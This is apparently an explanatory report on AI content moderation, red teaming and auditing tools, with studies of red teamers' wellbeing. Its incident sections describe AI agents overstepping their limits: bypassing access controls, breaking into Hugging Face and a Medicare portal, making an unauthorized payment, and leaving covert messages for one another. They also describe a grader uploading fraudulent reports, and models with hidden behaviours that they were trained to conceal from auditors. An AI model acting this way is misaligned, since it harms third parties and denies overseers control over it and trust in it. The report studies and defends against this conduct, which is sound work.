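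OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

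Older methods are still worth keeping. In the same tests, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all content. The model's reasoning can include invented policy wording, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the rule.

A policy written for a model must settle questions that a policy for people can leave open. A moderator who is unsure how to apply "take extra care with younger users" can ask a colleague, but a classifier that must answer "violation" or "safe" will choose one even if the policy is unclear. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes a policy on teenage self-harm for online platforms, written with Zentropi, a company that builds such classifiers. The policy sorts posts into four outcomes: remove, hide from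 recommendations behind a warning, hide from recommendations without one, or allow. The version for ages 13 to 15 removes posts about active suicidal thoughts, while the version for ages 13 to 17 leaves them up behind a warning.

### Testing a rewritten rule

The stolen messages offer a simple example. Suppose the usage policy forbids users to "summarize other people's private messages". A classifier could take this to mean messages that other people wrote, which would cover every incoming text and effectively ban the feature. It could also take it to mean messages from other people's phones, which would catch the customer but also the lawyer. A policy writer might replace the rule with this:

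> Flag a request if the messages come from another person's account or device and the user indicates that the owner has not agreed. Do not flag messages sent to the user, including group messages. If it is unclear whether the owner has agreed, do not flag the request.

To find out whether the new wording helps, the team needs requests that people have already labelled according to what the rule is meant to achieve. Here are invented results for 200 requests, of which 40 are violations:

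| Wording | Violations flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 of 40 | 64 of 160 | 36% | 90% |
| Rewritten | 32 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 80% | 80% |

The rewrite removes most false flags but misses four more violations. Among the missed cases, the team may find users who wrote that a husband had left his phone on the table and would be back soon, but never said he objected. The writer could count signs of secrecy as a lack of consent and test again, preferably on new requests, because the wording has been fitted to the old ones. Disagreements between labellers may also reveal cases the policy doesn't address, such as a father reading his nine-year-old's messages.

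Precision will be much lower in the live product, where violations are rarer. Vys labelled more than 1,100 items and deliberately included extra posts that required removal, since an ordinary sample would have contained too few. That helps a team measure recall but makes precision look better than it is. Suppose only one real request in 1,000 is a violation:

1. Among 100,000 requests, there are 100 violations, and the classifier flags 80 of them.
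2. It wrongly flags 8 of every 160 permitted requests, or 5%, which comes to 4,995 of the other 99,900.
3. Precision is 80 / (80 + 4,995), or about 1.6%.

A reviewer would have to read about 62 harmless conversations for each violation, which is a good reason to have a slower model check the flags first, as OpenAI does. It is also a reason to test every edit, because a badly worded rule can now reach the whole product without waiting for retraining.

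### When the agent breaks the rules

An agent can break a rule without its user asking it to. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't establish that the user violated a policy or that the agent ignored instructions, so someone still has to work out which of them, if either, was at fault. If it was the agent, banning the user won't help. Staff have to stop the agent, find out what it accessed, and warn the owners of the affected systems, who may not be customers.

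OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on June 26, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

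Many of the cases occurred during training or testing, so this kind of enforcement has to begin before release. Automated checks weren't always reliable at that stage. The model that graded the hospital-data task marked some answers correct despite the unauthorized access. In the most recent case, from October 6, the grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

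Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

The most serious OpenAI case shows how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Security staff opened an incident on July 5, after the agents' activity crashed an internal server, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. Staff rebuilt the server and the tests resumed.

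OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe ones, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants software to stop the activity in severe cases without waiting for a person.

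### The Medicare portal

Stopping an agent is only part of the response, as a breach in Australia shows. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament.

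| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to a record of it at OpenAI | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the government | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to confirmation of the flaw | September 10 to 15 | 5 days |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already documented the incident. OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's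 response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

Within a week of that email, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, and someone who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. The deadline is six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving third parties generally take longer, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one.

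The procedure is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to regulators, but not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The five days start when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a similar rule in Australia could have shortened the wait after August 12, but not the weeks before it, when OpenAI had not yet detected the breach in its own logs.

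## Protecting people who handle harmful material

When a user reports a threat that the summary feature played down, a moderator reads it and decides whether it breaks a rule. Moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. A red teamer testing the same feature has to write the threat, perhaps in the voice of a violent former partner, read the model's summary of it and, if the model handled it well, write a worse one.

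Gillespie and colleagues divide this work into taking on a persona, planning what that person would do, and judging the output. The persona may be a trafficker or a racist, and the tester may have to study such people to imitate them convincingly. The persona may also be harmless, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants advice on dieting. In both cases, the tester succeeds by getting a harmful answer.

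### How writing abuse might cause harm

The most detailed account of the possible harms is a position paper with no new data. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, compare four parts of a red teamer's job with older professions:

- Playing an abuser resembles acting. Some actors have confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas.
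- Imagining one harm after another resembles therapy and social work, where people can lose compassion if their efforts seem to make little difference.
- Documenting harmful output resembles conflict photography, where going back over the material can itself be traumatic.
- Repeating the whole process resembles content moderation, where distress can build up over time.

They also argue that taking part in something harmful affects people differently from watching it. One possible result is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates a person's moral beliefs. A red teamer who gets a model to write a convincing racist leaflet may feel guilty, even though that was the job and the public will never see the leaflet.

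Much of the evidence for this comes from people who did real harm, such as soldiers who had killed. A virtual-reality experiment is closer to red teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly, and they showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text. So writing abuse to a chatbot could well be stressful, but stress during an experiment is very different from a lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

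### What researchers have measured in red teamers

Between June and August 2023, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who did content moderation, data labelling or red teaming, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming. The nine spent a median of 15 hours a week reviewing or generating content, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours.

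Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study described guilt, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on alert. One had read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. But when 14 people, only one of them an AI tester, reviewed the findings in workshops, moral injury was among the problems they were least likely to recognize. The study shows that some red teamers experience moral injury, but it can't show how many.

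Survey respondents who spent more time on content reported worse sleep, with correlations of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours per day. These correlations would mean that hours account for roughly 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep. Higher scores on the sleep scale mean better sleep, so one would expect negative correlations, but the paper gives both without a minus sign. The finding that more hours went with worse sleep therefore relies on the paper's written description.

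In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the mood of 20 people before and after red teaming. The participants were students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom employers and others often regard as inferior. They had 45 minutes to make chatbots express that prejudice. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. Attacks averaged about seven exchanges, and the longest took 26.

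Distress and negative mood both rose, and the effects were large by the usual statistical convention. Participants also became less confident that other people valued their group, though their own self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One said that hearing the prejudice from an AI felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me". One man whose attacks all failed was still ashamed of having tried to make the model agree that he was inferior. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and some were proud of their successful attacks.

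The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of writing the prompts from the effect of reading the insults or thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. Participants took the second survey straight after the task, so the study didn't measure how long the distress lasted. Kim and colleagues had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a project without that screening might do more harm.

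### What moderators' health suggests

There is more evidence on content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected between June 2021 and August 2024 from 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. In the United States, it compares 19 moderators with 26 people in data labelling or technical support who didn't expect to see disturbing content. The US participants also had clinical interviews, which are more reliable than questionnaires for diagnosing conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

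| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | – | 15.8% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaire suggested that about a quarter of the US moderators had PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one of the 19. The questionnaires also showed no significant difference in PTSD or depression between the US moderators and the comparison workers. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. They didn't assess anyone before the job began, so some moderators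 may already have been unwell.

How many hours a day moderators spent on disturbing content didn't predict how severe their symptoms were. Employers may have capped those hours, which would leave too little variation to reveal an effect. The most common answers were two hours a day in the international group and three in the US group. Depression was more severe among moderators who thought poorly of their workplace's culture, though depressed people may also judge their employers more harshly. Avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, predicted worse symptoms three months later, but workplace culture didn't.

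These findings may not apply to red teamers. The few in the AURA survey spent fewer hours on content than the moderators did, but they also had to create some of it.

### Who gets the worst material

Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered testers no formal psychological support, although Ren and colleagues don't give a count. One contractor said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Testers supported one another informally or put up with the strain.

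A woman at an e-commerce company described how the job of checking AI-generated pornography passed from men to women. The red team was mostly male when she joined. A man who had left told her the material affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could damage men's physical health. Managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave all of this work to women. She also said the atmosphere was more normal when a woman presented pornographic examples than when a man did, which probably made the arrangement easier to accept.

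This is mainly one person's account, and only two of the 17 people interviewed were women. Still, it points to a problem with letting people refuse distressing work. The company moved the men because the pornography made them uncomfortable, but someone still had to check it, so the women got more of it.

Junior staff, such as the six juniors who faced 17 senior engineers or the red team of four part-time interns, may find it hard to refuse this work. An intern who hopes for a permanent job may not want to ask for a different task. But each example comes from a single interviewee, and all the interviews were in one country, so they aren't evidence of how common such teams are.

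Crowd workers are less likely than employed moderators to have a human resources department or company counselling, and they have little recourse if the work harms them, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

Choosing testers for their personal experience can improve the testing but harm the testers. Kim and colleagues' participants used insults they had heard in real life to write more realistic attacks, but this meant hearing similar insults again. One interviewee in the AURA study didn't want "a team full of white guys" testing a feature, but also worried about the long-term effect on people who repeatedly read abuse about their own group. A company that always gives racist material to its few Black testers may find more faults but harm those testers.

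### Which protections have evidence

Researchers have run experiments on altering images and on what moderators do during breaks. For other protections, the evidence is correlations, before-and-after comparisons and workers' opinions, and very little of it comes from red teamers.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) reports that partly blurring an image reduced negative feelings by about 26%, and 103 of 107 participants could still tell what it showed. A filter that made images look like paintings made some people more uneasy.

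Altering images has had mixed results in mock and real moderation work. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which moderators spent two weeks with unaltered images, then two weeks with either greyscale or blurred ones. Greyscale increased positive mood and blurring reduced it, but neither changed negative mood. The moderators found the blur frustrating. In another experiment, people who could adjust the blur with a slider had a more positive mood than those who saw unblurred images, while people with a fixed blur did not. Letting reviewers control the blur therefore seems sensible. Lewitzka and colleagues also warn that people may imagine something worse than what the blur hides.

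Replacing an image with a written description might help, but these studies didn't test it, and a description of child abuse can also be distressing. Blurring also can't protect red teamers from a threat they have just written. Some testers in the AURA study used prepared lists of prompts. These lists narrow the test, but one tester found it reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this".

In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), researchers randomly assigned people with moderation experience to ordinary breaks or to breaks with pictures of baby animals or landscapes, meant to cheer them up. According to *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), those with more than two years' experience reported more stress when their breaks included the pictures.

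Exposure limits are reasonable but unproven. The AURA survey linked longer hours to worse sleep, while Gauthier and colleagues found no link between hours and symptoms. They still recommend limits, because existing caps may explain that result. There is even less evidence for rotation, which moves people between kinds of work. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments based on advice for social workers. Rotation gives each person a break, but it also exposes more people to the material.

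Pendse and colleagues borrow debriefing methods from the theatre, suggesting that testers could use a separate computer account when playing an abuser and talk to colleagues afterwards about how it felt. These methods are inexpensive and seem unlikely to do harm, but the researchers cite no trial of them with red teamers. Kim and colleagues gave their participants a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but took the last measurements before both, so the study can't show whether either helped. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who had told more people about their job had milder symptoms. Non-disclosure agreements can discourage such conversations, though Pendse and colleagues suggest that the agreements may not cover a tester's feelings.

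All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Respondents rated it 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness. One interviewee found the sessions a waste because they couldn't discuss problems from outside work, and another said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". Stigma may also put people off. *Practices and Policies Around Wellness* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2022) found that stigma was the most widely acknowledged barrier for US investigators of child sexual abuse material.

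Low use of counselling doesn't show that people are well. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of a public red-teaming event for concluding that it was safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists. Research cited by Pendse and colleagues found less distress among moderators who talked to co-workers or had mental health services available, but no significant benefit from using the services. People may seek help because they feel worse, which could hide a real benefit.

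Between May 2022 and November 2023, Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who attended resilience training sessions during paid working time. The moderators' average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 after about a year, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout and resilience worsened slightly. The study had no untrained comparison group, and all the researchers worked for TaskUs. Only 131 moderators took part in the final measurement, so if the most distressed people had left by then, the average would understate the group's stress.

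Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. That suggests people will use a right to refuse if they can do so without penalty. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not have that freedom. A company that offers it also needs to decide whether someone else has to do the work and, if so, who.

### Labelling material to train a filter

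One university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study said that people have to label disturbing material to train the software meant to protect them, which he called a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. He said that long, repetitive labelling was mentally exhausting.

Suppose two people each read and label the same 5,000 gory summaries to train a classifier, for a total of 10,000 readings. The classifier then handles 90,000 of the 100,000 flagged summaries that staff would otherwise have read that year. People read far less gore overall, but if contractors do the labelling, they are exposed to it while the company's own reviewers get most of the benefit. Even a classifier that works from a written policy needs some labelled cases for testing.

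*Locating Risk* (2025) describes how people increasingly handle complex and sensitive content as software takes over routine labelling. For example, a reviewer might read 400 cases a day, 40 of them severe. If software removes 300 mild cases, 100 remain, including the 40 severe ones. If the employer then restores the daily total to 400 from the same filtered queue, the reviewer sees 160 severe cases a day. The employer could prevent this increase by limiting the number of severe cases per reviewer, but not by limiting hours alone.

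Red teamers may see a similar change. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using automated attackers, which can do some of the writing for testers, but people may still have to read the worst results. Zhang and colleagues collected their data in 2023, too early to show whether this makes the job easier. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining human work less visible, and that companies will then spend less on support for the people who do it.

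## Choosing and testing tools for this work

People still do much of this work with general-purpose software. In *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), a red teamer at Apple says that extending a test set means opening data files and "trying to hack together whatever we can". Apple's policy designers used documents and slides, and the clinicians in OpenAI's workshops used a spreadsheet.

Six of the difficulties that people in these jobs describe can be turned into requirements for a tool. Anyone choosing or building one can run the checks below on a few real cases.

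| Requirement | Evidence for it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Link each rule to real cases | Apple's designers relied on scattered bug reports and hand-picked examples | Open a rule and list cases it gets right and wrong |
| Show coverage | One designer couldn't tell whether the policy covered everything | Find a harm or a language that nobody has tested |
| Record reasons and versions | Senior managers asked why rules existed, and documents fell out of step | Find out who last changed a rule, and why |
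| Test a draft rule at once | The clinicians couldn't see how a rule would change the model's answers | Change one word and rerun 50 old cases |
| Replay a failure after a fix | One clean retest may be luck | Run a recorded attack 50 times on the new version |
| Fit existing review meetings | Designers settle hard cases in meetings | Show a case at the next meeting without copying it onto a slide |

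PolicyPad lets writers test a draft immediately, and Policy Projector links rules to cases. A company would still have to connect either tool to its own models, bug reports and meetings. One red teamer in *Exploring Empty Spaces* wanted to load the company's own harm taxonomy, because somebody has to translate every finding by hand if the tool uses different categories.

To let a team replay a failure, the record should include the whole conversation, the feature's standing instructions, the model version and settings, the rule in force, and the reason someone called the answer a failure. Suppose a team stores the message that produced a gory summary but not the standing instructions, which an engineer later rewrites. If the same message now produces a clean summary, the team can't tell whether its fix worked or the new instructions happened to help.

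### Dividing an audit between people and agents

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, split a red-teaming exercise, which they call an audit, into six steps and decided how much an AI agent should do in each. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), tests a shopping chatbot. Its design draws on earlier research and 15 meetings over four months with three people who audit AI in e-commerce.

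| Step | Level of automation | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Assisted | An agent suggests attacks, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | Reserved to people | The auditor reads the chatbot's answer and decides what to try next |
| Reflect | Assisted | An agent flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | Assisted | An agent drafts the report, and the auditor edits and submits it |
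| Combine reports | Automated | An agent groups them by attack, failure and product |
| Review | Reserved to people | Staff decide which findings matter |

In the first step, the auditor describes a shopper and a product, and the agent proposes three messages with a reason for each. In one message, the shopper says their mother can't afford her medication and asks which supplements would control her blood sugar. The chatbot fails on safety if it recommends a supplement as a substitute for the medication.

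In February 2026, 71 students from one course at a US university tried the system. Most had never done red teaming. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures with the agents and 12 minutes without them. About half used the agents first.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks, all auditors | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
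| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty of the 71 student auditors had a higher success rate with the agents, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing with or without them. As a group, the students tried every attack strategy and looked for every type of failure even without the agents, so the agents mainly got each person to try more of them. That would matter more to a company with three testers than to one with 71.

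### Following the suggestions

Of the 71 auditors, 33 sent only suggested attack messages, 21 sent only their own, and 17 sent both. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined. Six described how the suggestions held them back, including one who "started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style".

Copying the style may have helped. Messages that auditors wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available and 4.4% when they weren't. But a team whose members all pick up the same style will tend to find the same faults.

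Auditors changed very little of what the agents produced in the later steps. The agent that looks for failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges. The auditor's category matched the agent's in 264 of those, and the severity matched in 222. When a draft report was available, auditors submitted it unedited in 150 of 160 cases. One auditor said that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

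People should agree with a flag that is right, so agreement alone doesn't prove over-reliance. But the auditors judged that only 51 attacks succeeded, so they counted at least 224 of the flagged exchanges as failed attacks. Nearly all of these exchanges still carried the agent's failure category. Auditors apparently left the label in place without believing that the chatbot had failed.

The success rate has a related weakness, because the researchers used a language model to determine each auditor's verdict from the auditor's notes and final report. In the assisted condition, another language model had drafted most of those reports, so the wording of the drafts could explain some of the rise from 4.0% to 14.2%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't separate better attacks from different readings of the answers, and they suggest having experts judge the conversations without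 knowing which condition they came from. They also tested the agents only together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

### What four practitioners asked for

Four practitioners, all at or working with the same e-commerce platform, then spent about an hour each with the tool and the students' results. They wanted to see how many times the students had tested something as well as how often it failed. Three privacy failures would be alarming in four attempts but might not be in 400. HAAC's dashboard keeps the unsuccessful attacks for this reason, though one practitioner complained of clicking through too many rows to get the rates.

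They disagreed about what to look at first. One began with the most common type of failure and another with the most severe. A third would escalate privacy, fairness and policy problems no matter how rare they were. A tool that combines frequency, severity and type of problem into one priority score would suit at most one of them. It would also recreate the results-actionability gap if nobody could see the conversations behind the score.

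The third practitioner also asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". Others described a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. In that cycle, a report is more useful as a test someone can rerun later than as a document.

Practitioners were also concerned about the agents themselves. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said. They wanted to know when the attack strategies had last been updated and whether these included current jailbreaks. One worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages".

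These checks affect how a team reads its own results. If the share of flagged answers falls from 12% to 6% after a model update, the model may have improved, or someone may have changed the agent that flags them. To find out, the team can replay the old attacks on the new model and run both versions of the flagging agent on the answers. If the old version still flags 12%, the drop came from the change to the agent.

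### Three other tools for finding failures

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool for ordinary users to look for bias in an image generator. Forty-five students used it for 40 minutes and could then discuss one another's findings on a forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, and 17 students posted 62 comments. Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living then reviewed the tool and the reports.

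The simplest feature, a view that shows the results of two prompts side by side, seems to have been the most useful. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved this kind of comparison. A policy writer testing the summary feature could use the same view to compare, for example, summaries of the same threat made by a husband and by a stranger.

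WeAudit also showed students examples of harmful images, with an explanation of the harm. Students who looked at more examples reported more harms per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77. However, students who used the examples heavily often submitted close variations on them. One saw an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then reported professional and unprofessional headshots. The correlation therefore partly reflects imitation, and keen students may also have both viewed more examples and reported more harms.

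The tool listed topics that others had neglected, to encourage people to cover a wider range. Twelve of the 45 students said that seeing others' topics nudged them towards neglected ones. Race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and nobody filed a report tagged with both education and disability. One practitioner suggested paying a bonus for unexplored categories.

The report form asked what the student had seen, why it was harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the fault. Practitioners particularly valued the explanation of why the fault was harmful and to whom. They learned less from a check in which 84 crowd workers said whether they understood each report. On average about 80% did, but in a few cases most did not understand a harm that every member of the research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from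 minority groups with few members among the crowd workers. A tool that ranks findings by majority vote could therefore give a low rank to the ones a company most needs outsiders to find.

The study had no group working without WeAudit, so it can't show that the tool led students to find more. Practitioners also judged the reports only in an interview, without having to fix anything. Three of the researchers, Deng, Holstein and Eslami, also worked on HAAC and *PersonaTeaming*, so the three projects aren't fully independent evidence for this style of tool.

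Amplio, the tool in *Exploring Empty Spaces*, helps red teamers fill gaps in an existing test set. It shows prompts as dots on a map and offers three ways to create new prompts near a chosen dot: add or remove a concept with a slider, blend two prompts, or ask a language model for variations. Eighteen red teamers at Apple tried each method on 1,000 prompts for about eight minutes, in varying order, and produced 1,218 new prompts.

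Participants gave the tool an average rating of 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.78 for willingness to use it again. Fourteen ranked the language model's variations as the most useful method, though some found them repetitive and six ran into refusals from the model. The sliders could produce nonsense. For example, a prompt about spying on a girlfriend became a question about watching "people's phones and knees".

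These results don't show that Amplio improves red teaming. The study compared the three methods with one another, not with the usual way of working. Nobody sent the 1,218 new prompts to a target model, so the study didn't measure how many faults, if any, they would expose.

*PersonaTeaming* did run the attacks. Eleven practitioners described a character, and the tool rewrote a harmful request as that character might put it. One described a product designer, and the tool produced a request for a speech against spending time on accessibility for disabled people. The attack succeeded. Several practitioners used the AI's further suggestions as starting points for different ideas of their own.

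People who made more edits after the first suggestion tended to have more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters tended to have fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people, one or two of them could account for much of either figure. Everyone also worked by hand first, then with a list of attack styles, and then with the characters. The last session was three times as long, so any advantage in it could come from practice or extra time.

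Participants thought the tool shouldn't replace human red teamers. One said its prompts mostly sounded like outsiders describing a group. Writing in the third person unexpectedly helped some people, who found it easier to push towards harmful content when the character wasn't "I". That fits the advice to let testers keep some distance from the abuse they write.

### Auditing agents inside AI companies

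In all of these tools a person still sends the attack, but AI companies also use agents that conduct the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* describes an open-source tool in which one model invents users and software for the tested model to deal with. The tool then scores and summarizes what happened. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and passed development of the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026.

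*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes an investigator model that runs 2,300 sessions with each model being tested, based on about 1,150 scenarios. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the results on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. People write the scenarios by hand, so the audit depends on what they thought to include.

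Anthropic uses the audits in the documents it publishes with its models. It called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, but reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, separate tests for cheating and reports from staff who had tried the model.

Researchers test auditing agents by planting faults for them to find. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic red-teaming agent wrote the attacks itself and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

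*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, using 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An investigator agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

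The researchers then gave the agent extra tools. The best one, which had a second model generate many varied prompts for the target to continue, raised the figure to 58.0%. Summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the original figure slightly, to 30.9%, although they helped with some behaviours. Several tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent, which ignored them, got lost in irrelevant results or failed to draw a conclusion. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might use the tools better. The same lesson applies to tools for people, because a builder who tests only the accuracy of a tool's output doesn't know whether using it will help anybody find more faults.

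Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code. By their measure, this raised how often its transcripts passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often models cheated on the coding tasks didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted that result much. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic started some audits of Mythos 5 from real internal coding sessions.

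Even realistic scenarios need independent judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. One of Anthropic's reports includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the text but isn't an outside opinion.

### A trial that could show whether a tool helps

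Suppose a company wants to know whether a new red-teaming tool is better than its usual methods. It recruits 40 testers and prepares two closed test versions of the summary feature, A and B. Engineers plant ten faults of similar difficulty in each. One fault makes the feature repeat gore from film scripts, another makes it soften threats from relatives, and another makes it refuse to summarize messages about surgery.

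Each tester spends two hours on one version with the tool and two hours on the other without it. Ten testers go into each group:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A, usual methods | Version B, new tool |
| 2 | Version A, new tool | Version B, usual methods |
| 3 | Version B, usual methods | Version A, new tool |
| 4 | Version B, new tool | Version A, usual methods |

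This arrangement, called counterbalancing, stops practice, tiredness or an easier version from favouring the tool. In the Policy Projector and *PersonaTeaming* trials, which did not use it, everyone used the new tool last.

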